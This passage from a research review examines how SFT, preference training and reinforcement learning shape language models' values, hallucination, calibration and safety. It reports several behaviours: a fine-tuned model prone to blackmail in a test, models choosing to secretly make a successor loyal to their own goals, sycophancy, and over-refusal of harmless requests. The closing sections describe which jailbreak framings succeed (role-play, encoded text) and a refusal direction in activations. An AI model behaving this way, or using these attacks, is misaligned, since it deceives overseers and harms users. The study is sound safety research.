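Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of task instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model, had a different effect. Support for immigration rose by 0.15, opposition fell by 0.15, and the neutral share hardly changed. Bhatia and colleagues also classified the examples in both datasets that related to their questions. About 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but the model also picked up opinions from them.

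The researchers looked at 500 of WildChat's "neutral" examples and found that 62% were refusals to take a position and 38% were balanced discussions. So a good deal of what SFT taught was GPT-3.5's habit of saying it has no opinions. Whether that habit is a value or a manner of speaking is debatable, but it is part of a model's character.

On abortion, SFT on WildChat lowered the share of answers in support by 30 percentage points and the share opposed by 43. Neither share can fall below zero, so at least 30% of the base model's answers must have been in support and at least 43% opposed. The base model therefore took a side at least 73% of the time, but not reliably the same side, and a developer who skips SFT would start from roughly this behavior. The prompt was only the question followed by "Response:", so some of these answers may have read like one person's comment in an online argument.

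*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly found that, across model families, instruction-tuned models expressed a narrower range of values than their base models. The centre of that range also shifted, in a direction that differed from model to model. The comparison treats alignment training as a single step, so it doesn't show which stage narrowed the range.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They conclude that preference training caused little or no drift in the models' values. With UltraFeedback, the share of neutral answers on abortion fell by 0.05 to 0.13, depending on the algorithm, whereas SFT on WildChat had raised it by 0.73.

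The conclusion is weaker for other topics. On climate action, SFT raised the neutral share by 0.25, after which PPO lowered it by 0.18 and SimPO by 0.24. If these figures come from the same Llama model, as the paper's discussion implies, each method reversed most of the increase from SFT.

The proposed explanation for the small drifts is a low "value gap", meaning that in most pairs the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. This fits the theory, which predicts small drifts in traits that the training doesn't score.

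Differences in learning rate complicate the comparison between stages. SFT used a learning rate 40 times that of PPO and SimPO, which may partly explain why those two methods had so little effect. Learning rate explains the DPO result less easily, because DPO's rate was half that of SFT and the same DPO settings produced very large changes with different data.

### Comparisons that disagree about values

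To widen the value gap, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two preference datasets. For each one, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answers were the preferred ones, and in the other version the opposing answers were. Here are the results for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, as the change in the share of the preferred stance:

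| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
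| Death penalty | oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

PPO stayed close to the SFT model's stances. SimPO moved some topics moderately, mostly towards support. DPO moved all of them a long way.

Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours and shifts it only partway towards one it doesn't. Immigration fits this description, because opposition rose by 0.46 but didn't become the dominant stance. (The main text labels this figure as support, but the full results show that it is the change in opposition.) Other topics fit badly. When the preferred answers were the opposing ones, opposition rose by more than 0.5 on five of the 11 topics, so it must have become the majority stance on each of them. On abortion it rose by 0.90, in a model that SFT had made almost entirely neutral. DPO can evidently override SFT when the signal is clear enough.

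The ranking of the algorithms is less secure. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. And PPO was not always so conservative. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO's 0.26. (The results for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca are identical to the last digit, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.)

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, but the penalty doesn't explain why the models trained on Alpaca changed so much more. A more likely reason is that the reward model was trained only on answers that took a side. It had no clear basis for scoring the WildChat model's mostly neutral answers, but it could distinguish between the Alpaca model's answers, which took sides more often. If this is right, PPO might also change a base model's opinions quite easily, since a base model's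 answers take sides too.

The paper describes the effect of $\beta$ in DPO in a puzzling way, with a smaller value keeping the model closer to the reference and a larger one allowing more drift. The usual reading is the reverse, which follows from the exact solution that DPO relies on. The appendix plots answers at several values of $\beta$ that support the paper's description, but only for one model and three topics. A short run could in principle behave this way, because $\beta$ also multiplies the DPO gradient, so a small value makes the first updates smaller. But Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels this scaling. The description may be a mistake, and one small test is weak evidence for setting $\beta$ against the usual practice.

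The stance labels also have problems on some topics. Training on answers written to oppose racism raised the measured "support" on that topic by 0.18, probably because GPT-4o sometimes counted support for anti-racism as "support", not because the model became more racist.

### Olmo 3 grows safer, then less safe

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) studies a complete training pipeline instead of a constructed one. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct suits this because its developer published the data and a checkpoint for every stage. The model's safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

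*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, their longer account of the work, uses about 44,000 test questions, each involving an implicit choice between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A language model judges how strongly each answer favours each value. The same kind of formula that turns preferences into reward scores then turns these judgements into a score for every value, and the scores determine the ranking. Ranks are relative, so this method can show that safety fell below other values in the model's answers, but not how safe the model was.

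Olmo's values changed most during DPO and the SFT stage that taught ordinary instruction-following. They changed less during an earlier SFT stage on long reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had the least effect because it used only verifiable rewards. The finding supports the view that models such as R1-Zero keep most of their base model's values, although Olmo had already been through SFT before its reinforcement learning.

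Olmo's DPO stage changed the model's values considerably, whereas the ordinary preference data in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment did not. The developers had curated the preference pairs, but the training still moved the model away from caution, which nobody intended. Much of this shift reflects how readily the model refuses requests, since many of the safety-related values rise and fall with its refusal rate.

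Sun and colleagues could predict the changes during DPO before any training. For each preference pair, they ran both answers through the model and subtracted its internal activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They then measured how far the average difference pointed towards each value:

$$a_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i,y_{w,i})-h(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\cdot u_v$$

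$h$ is the model's activations, and $u_v$ is a direction inside the model that represents value $v$. Ranking the values by $a_v$ matched the order of the actual changes with a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The method predicts which values will rise most, but not by how much. Its predictions depend on the model as well as the dataset, because the activations come from the model about to be trained. The same pairs could therefore give different predictions for a base model.

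They trained the Olmo SFT model with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which the preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones. Contrary to their prediction, the model became less safe. Its own answers were already much safer than even the preferred ones, which are old and often fairly bad. A base model starts out less safe than Olmo did after SFT, so the same comparisons might make it safer. Preference data may therefore have opposite effects depending on whether SFT came first. If so, results from SFT models are an unreliable guide to what happens when a base model is trained directly on preferences.

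### Gemini and its teachers

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a simpler result for much larger models in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026). Two members of the team also worked on the Olmo study. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the finished products. The two versions of each model scored much the same on moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of these traits and that reinforcement learning contributes little, but they limit the claim to Gemini.

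In this experiment, reinforcement learning added little after SFT. Judging the effect of skipping SFT would require testing reinforcement learning without it.

SFT can also carry the effects of reinforcement learning from one model to another, because the example answers often come from a model that has already been through it. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, a follow-up by Google DeepMind, shows how much the source of the answers matters. The team had several models answer 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each model's answers.

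The model fine-tuned on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired two of Gemini's odd traits. It often doubted that the year was 2026, and it was prone to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when the fine-tuning used the same prompts with the answers Olmo had learned from, which came from two other models.

Prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date made up about 7% of the data. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed most of the date confusion, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect. The other Gemini answers seem to be enough to cause the confusion on their own.

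Unlike the other two traits, distress when a user repeatedly says that an answer is wrong depended on which prompts the data contained and hardly at all on where the answers came from. Gemini also showed more distress than Olmo after SFT on identical data, which points to a difference in pretraining. One hypothesis is that the model falls back on behaviour learned in pretraining where SFT data doesn't specify how to behave. Skipping SFT would leave far more behaviour unspecified.

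Training directly against a reward model prevents this kind of inheritance, because the model learns only from its own answers. Inheritance is still possible in offline preference training, where the preferred answers usually come from other models.

### What pretraining leaves behind

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects a model's own behavior. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

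The models then faced two-option questions as "an AI assistant". In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the official specification or, secretly, to the model's own goals. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned option:

| Pretraining text | Topics covered by the synthetic documents | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
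| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect indifference between the two options more than a preference for the worse one. The 6% is the most impressive figure, because no synthetic documents covered those questions. But choosing the better of two written options is easier than behaving well when no options are given.

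All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO, with over two million conversations in the SFT stage. When also prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So SFT and DPO together did not erase the difference. Oddly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad habit may be easier to correct in training if the model has learned it clearly.

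By contrast, Bhatia and colleagues' models changed their opinions within the first tenth of SFT. The results probably differ because SFT replaced the base models' tendencies on subjects its data covered and left many of the others in place. WildChat contains many answers on political topics, or at least many refusals to discuss them. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' SFT data mostly concern users who want something harmful, and have little to do with an AI that might deceive its developers or resist shutdown.

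*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers some support for this. It measures the preferences of models trained along five paths built from SFT, DPO and GRPO, both on questions that the training covered and on questions it didn't. For OLMo-2-7B, the strength of preferences related to political party, education and religion averaged 35 to 37 points on covered questions and 14 to 26 on the others. These figures average over all five paths, so they can't show what SFT itself contributed.

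### What would replace SFT?

A developer who skips SFT and uses ordinary preference data will probably get a model with the base model's opinions and a better style. On contested topics, it would take sides often and inconsistently. The model could still learn to decline to give an opinion, but only if the preference pairs include responses that do so and labellers reward them.

Developers could also supply the missing values deliberately, and the DPO results on opposed answers suggest that this would work. *Open Character Training* (2025) does something similar for whole personalities. The researchers wrote a short constitution for each of 11 personas, generated preference pairs from it, trained with DPO, and then applied SFT using text in which the model reflects on its own character. Although DPO came before SFT here, all three starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the personas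 replaced an assistant character built by earlier training.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues warn in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that training a model in one value can alter its behaviour on others, because values are interrelated. Training in some values can also make it more sycophantic or more addictive to use. An SFT dataset at least contains answers that combine many values, whereas a set of narrow comparisons doesn't control how the model balances them.

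Developers could also put the desired character into pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. A model trained this way could go straight to preference training with better tendencies than an ordinary base model, but it would still have learned by imitating curated text, just at an earlier stage.

A more cautious option is to keep SFT but try to remove examples that involve values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used this approach to prepare base models for DPO experiments. The researchers didn't want to apply DPO to a base model directly, but they worried that ordinary SFT would shift the model's values. They took 50,000 examples from a public SFT dataset, had a language model flag any that touched on one of 66 values, and fine-tuned base models on 19,748 of the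 unflagged examples.

This is a sensible way to teach the format of a conversation without much of the character, and it would be a useful middle case between full SFT and none. However, the Gemini results suggest it may not be fully neutral. Removing every example that mentioned a date did not eliminate date confusion, so examples about spreadsheets or chemistry may still pass on traits of the model that wrote them.

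## Does skipping SFT make a model more honest, or only different in manner?

Skipping SFT removes one known cause of invented answers, but it doesn't make a model honest. The reward largely determines what a model does when it lacks an answer, and direct training usually bases the reward on a check of the final answer, which encourages guessing. Differences in manner are easier to trace to SFT than differences in honesty.

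### Does imitation teach a model to invent?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that SFT can teach a model to hallucinate, or confidently state things that are false. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports two examples from the talk. If the SFT data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the model learned in pretraining that it is science fiction, the example teaches the model to answer from what it has learned. But if the data includes a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and pretraining never covered it, the example teaches the model to answer without having learned the answer, even though the one in the data ("Solo") is correct.

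The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) expanded on this in a note, arguing that "supervised training teaches the model to lie". His argument covers only questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, not requests such as summarising a text or writing a story. People who write SFT answers can't see what the model knows, so they can't avoid training it on answers it doesn't know. In reinforcement learning, the model gives its own answers. Invented ones are usually wrong and score badly, so the model should learn to rely on what it knows or to decline.

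Neither Goldberg nor Schulman proposed skipping SFT. Goldberg points out that a model may never write "I don't know", which would leave nothing to reward, so he suggests some SFT first to introduce the phrase. This is the cold-start problem again. Schulman wanted to use SFT to show the model how to hedge and admit mistakes, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Their argument therefore supports adding reinforcement learning to SFT rather than dropping SFT.

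Pretraining is imitation too, so the argument also applies to it. Web pages contain many confident answers from people who had information the model lacks, so a base model has already been trained extensively to imitate such answers.

### Testing the argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They asked it each question many times and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

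The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and learning them made it worse at recalling other facts. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, a model should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and about 36.4% after learning the whole dataset.

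The damage was greatest when every example contained an unknown fact and training continued for 50 passes. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped after 5 to 10 passes. So SFT can cause hallucination, but stopping early or removing the unknown facts largely prevents it. Gekhman and colleagues add that DPO may have the same problem, since its data can also contain unknown facts. If so, running DPO directly on a base model would not avoid it.

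In Kang, Wallace and colleagues' *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), SFT itself taught a model to admit ignorance. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each trivia question from the base model Llama 2 7B, and called a question unfamiliar if more than half were wrong. A model fine-tuned on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions instead declined more often as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers placed the same number of "I don't know" answers at random, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often.

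This weakens Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can solve the problem. A developer can estimate which questions a model can answer correctly by sampling from it, then write SFT data to match.

Kang and colleagues also trained models with PPO, giving 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$$

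points from answering, so it should decline whenever $p$ is below 0.6. The trained model did decline more as questions became less familiar. When declining also cost 3 points, it guessed. The reward therefore controls what the model does when it is unsure. But these runs started from an SFT model that had learned to say "I don't know" 40% of the time, so they don't show whether a base model could have found that answer by itself.

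### Direct training often rewards guessing

A reward like R1-Zero's gives a model no credit for admitting ignorance, so the model does better to guess whenever the guess might be right. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites two studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline to answer, even when a question had no answer.

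*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compared released reasoning models with earlier or non-reasoning versions. Three models were trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT. Their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero, and from 64.1% to 58.5% for DAPO-Qwen-32B. Four models with both SFT and reinforcement learning improved by 2 to 4 points. Models with only SFT mostly got worse.

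The comparison is uneven, so this is weaker evidence against skipping SFT than it looks. The models trained without SFT were compared with base models, whereas three of the four that had both stages were compared with models already trained as assistants. One of those three, Qwen3-32B, was compared with itself with reasoning switched off. The developers also used different data and rewards. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, concludes that such comparisons can't isolate the cause, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train any models themselves.

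Lower accuracy may not mean more fabrication either, since a model that never finishes its answer is unhelpful but hasn't asserted anything false. About 15% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA came from reasoning that looped, in some cases until it ran out of space. The model got 65.6% of questions wrong, so looping affected nearly 10% of all questions and could explain up to half of its 20-point fall in accuracy.

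Yao and colleagues also report that models trained without SFT lost internal information about their own uncertainty. That result is doubtful because nine of the ten numbers in their table for this test are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error.

Other evidence conflicts with Yao and colleagues' findings. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more hallucination in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3 on three benchmarks, although R1 was trained with both SFT and RL and improved on Yao and colleagues' tests. Bhaskar and colleagues' models trained without SFT also recalled obscure facts slightly better than those trained with it. The largest gap was for Llama without thinking, which scored 29.5% without SFT and 24.5% with it.

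### Rewarding honest confidence

A different reward can make directly trained models much more candid about uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of success. An answer with a 30% chance earns 0.09 on average if the model reports 30% confidence, and −0.27 if it claims 90%.

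The researchers trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Training | Trained task | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

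Accuracy was 63.0% with the correctness reward and 62.1% with the calibration reward, so rewarding candour barely reduced accuracy. The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time, and the error in its stated confidence was 0.37, which implies that it stated almost complete certainty about everything. It had not been trained to state its confidence, though, so part of the error may come from that lack of training.

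Damani and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of skipping SFT. In a mathematics version of the experiment, they first gave one model a short SFT stage on 500 of the base model's own solutions, to which DeepSeek-R1 had added discussions of uncertainty. This model was the best calibrated on both mathematics and other subjects. But its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly, while that of the model without SFT did not. They suspect the drop occurred because SFT made the model forget some of what it had learned.

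SFT probably helped with calibration by increasing exploration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models in ordinary reinforcement learning try only a few confidence values per question. An SFT stage designed for calibration doubled that number, and calibration improved without loss of accuracy.

SFT can also leave a model with a fixed habit of sounding sure. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a reward like Damani and colleagues' had no effect on an instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After 437 steps its stated confidence was still above 0.9, although only 69% to 81% of its answers were correct over most of the run. SFT alone, on better-calibrated examples, reduced the calibration error to 0.03. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, so it is unclear whether the habit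 was that hard to change.

### "Features as Rewards"

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports the largest recent gap between SFT and reinforcement learning on hallucination. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to flag claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, correct or withdraw each flagged claim. Other probes scored its response, and those scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied the labels for training the probes.

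The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of that reduction depended on the probes continuing to flag claims while the model wrote. Without any flags, the trained model produced 10% fewer hallucinations than it did before training.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on examples of corrections and withdrawals:

| Reduction in hallucinations | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
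|---|---|---|
| Corrections inserted as the model writes | 39.4% | 58% |
| Corrections recorded separately | 9.6% | 31% |
| No corrections | about 0% | 10% |

The untrained model achieved about 31% when the system inserted its corrections, so SFT added only about 8 points and reinforcement learning about 27.

The SFT result comes from one random seed and weak data, which the original model wrote itself. The reported number of training steps implies about 176,400 examples, close to the 176,537 responses that Gemini graded as successful, so the researchers probably filtered out the failures. Even so, 57% of the successful responses were withdrawals, which are easier than corrections. SFT could mainly make the model do more reliably what it already did sometimes. Reinforcement learning used nearly 12 million responses, and the model improved during training. An SFT dataset of good corrections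 from a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

More importantly, every model in the study started from Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares two ways of training an existing assistant. The results support Schulman's recipe of SFT followed by reinforcement learning at least as well as they support direct training.

### Flattery, length and exploiting the scorer

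Reward training introduces its own distortions. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. People can reward only what convinces them, which isn't always true. In slides for a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert lists the effects of taking reward training too far, including stock phrases, repetition, excessive apology and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Training makes small biases in the preference data towards flattery, length and heavy formatting much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues' models, for example, became wordier and more inclined to praise their own answers.

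A reward for honesty can also train a model to give up true claims. Prasad and colleagues' probes sometimes flagged claims that were true. Before training, the model kept such claims 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the random seed. Afterwards it almost never did, because the reward gave no credit for keeping a claim. The headline reduction already subtracts the harm from these false alarms, which were much rarer than correct flags. But a model that always withdraws its claims when challenged is close to sycophantic. An earlier version of the project used a language model's written judgments as the reward, and the trained model hallucinated more than before because the judge was bad at telling good corrections from poor ones.

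In theory, starting from a base model could make these distortions either better or worse. Suppose a reward model accidentally adds 0.3 points for flattery. With $\beta=0.1$, ideal training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^3\approx20$, whatever the reference model. If the base model flatters users 5% of the time, training raises that rate to 51%, but if SFT has already raised it to 30%, training takes it to 90%. These rates are invented, but they show how a base model could end up less flattering with the same reward model. But a base model must change more to become a useful assistant, so a developer may weaken the KL penalty or train for longer, and either would strengthen the distortion.

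A base model may also produce more text that the reward model can't judge. Kang and colleagues showed how much this matters for facts. They trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model that both reward models were built from. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers had learned to give high scores to facts it couldn't check, so it overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects. These are the shares of true facts in the resulting models' answers:

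| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then PPO with the GPT-3.5-based reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then PPO with the Llama-based reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model invented a yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with the Llama-based reward described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

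Whether the same remedy would work as well in direct training is untested, because all of these runs started from SFT models.

### Tone and legible reasoning

SFT has a more obvious effect on manner. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which models learned mostly the style of their fine-tuning data and few of its facts. That style can include how a model appears to think. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted their SFT models to plan before answering. Because Google doesn't reveal Gemini's actual reasoning, they asked Gemini to write a simulated version and trained the SFT models to imitate it. A tidy plan from such a model may therefore be imitation, and it isn't evidence that the model worked out its answer that way.

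Directly trained models have no such examples to copy, so their manner comes from the base model, the prompt template and whatever behaviour the reward reinforces. If the reward checks only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning readable. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning.

Yao and colleagues provide some figures on this. They had a language model look for two faults in wrong answers to trivia questions, using one model from each type of training:

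| Training | Model | Repeats a flawed line of thought | Answer doesn't match its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| SFT only | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 17.9% | 1.7% |

The SFT-only model repeated itself most, so skipping SFT can't be the only cause of repetition. Answers that didn't match the model's reasoning were most common without SFT, which matters for honesty because people may read the reasoning to check a model's conclusions. But GLM is much larger than DeepMath-Zero, and one model of each type is too few to settle the question. A fair test would give matched models the same reinforcement learning, with and without SFT, and ask people to follow their reasoning.

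Developers can reward legibility directly instead of relying on SFT for it. Prasad and colleagues penalised corrections that their judge rated unreadable, and training left the model's general manner mostly unchanged. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The model also made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. But the model was already a fluent assistant before this training, and it would probably be harder to make a base model's reasoning readable through reward alone.

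### Which differences come from skipping SFT?

Few experiments have changed the SFT stage while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics runs, skipping SFT made the model's confidence less accurate but preserved the model's accuracy on other subjects. In Bhaskar and colleagues' runs, it slightly improved recall of obscure facts and left the model with much less of the writing style that the other models had learned from Gemini. These effects were found in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the SFT examples came wholly or partly from stronger models, so another set of examples might have different effects.

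Skipping SFT plausibly makes a model invent less, because Gekhman and colleagues showed that training a model to imitate facts it doesn't know makes it invent more. But nobody has shown that a directly trained model is more willing to say "I don't know", and if it is rewarded only for correct answers, it is probably less willing. Skipping SFT also plausibly makes reasoning harder to read, and R1-Zero is the best example. There isn't enough evidence to say whether skipping SFT would increase or reduce flattery and padding.

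## Is safe behaviour harder to break when SFT is skipped?

There is no good evidence that skipping SFT makes safe behaviour harder to break. Nobody seems to have attacked two models that differ only in whether SFT came before their preference training. Small models became much harder to jailbreak when they were trained on rejected answers as well as by ordinary imitation, but that method still relies mostly on imitation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards tends to leave a model about as safe as it was, so a base model trained that way stays unsafe. Both SFT and RLHF tend to produce refusals that depend on the first few words of an answer.

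### Learning from rejected answers

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The first version used plain SFT. The second used reasoning-augmented SFT, their term for SFT in which the model also imitates reasoning about whether the request is harmful. The third used ORPO, which adds a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss.

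Each model received 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and 420 from StrongREJECT. It also received 250 harmless requests that can sound suspicious, such as where to buy a can of Coke.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | StrongREJECT attacks that worked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
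| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, untrained | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, untrained | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

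Plain SFT refused more harmless requests than either alternative in all three models, yet it also let through more StrongREJECT attacks. The SFT models may have learned to refuse suspicious wording more than harmful intent, in which case a harmful request framed as fiction would get past them.

Results for each kind of attack fit this. Role-play worked on the Llama SFT model 65% of the time, and a "happy to help" framing worked 57% of the time. Such attacks worked on the Gemma SFT model about 50% to 60% of the time. The rates fell to roughly 10% to 20% with reasoning and to almost zero with ORPO. There were only 60 prompts of each kind, so the true rate behind a measured 65% could be about 52% to 76%, but the gap between the methods is far larger than that uncertainty.

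Qwen, by contrast, mostly resisted role-play but was vulnerable to requests in simple codes, such as text with the vowels removed. Even after ORPO, 11 of the 60 vowel-free prompts succeeded, making up most of the 16 successes across all the StrongREJECT attacks.

It is less clear that ORPO's loss function caused this result. The training data differed between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as matched. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they trained it on 11,179 BeaverTails prompts. It therefore had nearly three times as much safety data and apparently no ordinary instructions.

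That difference could explain much of the resistance to attack. It doesn't explain as easily why the ORPO models refused fewer harmless requests than the SFT models, since training only on safety prompts would more likely make them refuse more. Seeing a bad answer next to a good one may have taught the ORPO models which requests to refuse.

Even so, this does not test preference signals alone. Nguyen and colleagues gave ORPO's preference term the same small weight that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, so training was still mostly imitation. They left out online reinforcement learning because it generates new data during training, which would have made the methods harder to compare. ORPO also generalised worst on safety in Janiak and colleagues' comparison of preference methods, so it may be better than plain SFT but worse than methods that rely less on imitation.

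One of the three starting models, Qwen3-8B, may not have been a base model. The paper says all three were, but it also describes Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model with a switchable thinking mode, which is true of the version Qwen had already trained as an assistant. Before any safety training, Qwen3-8B let through only half as many StrongREJECT attacks as the other two models and refused far more harmless requests. The Llama and Gemma results are therefore the safer guide to training from a base model.

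### What changes inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the internal machinery of refusal. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. They ran 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts through each model and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$$

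Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ for prompt $i$, $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are the harmful and harmless prompts, and $N$ is 256. The result, $\mathbf{r}^{(l)}$, is called the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations should make refusal more likely, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

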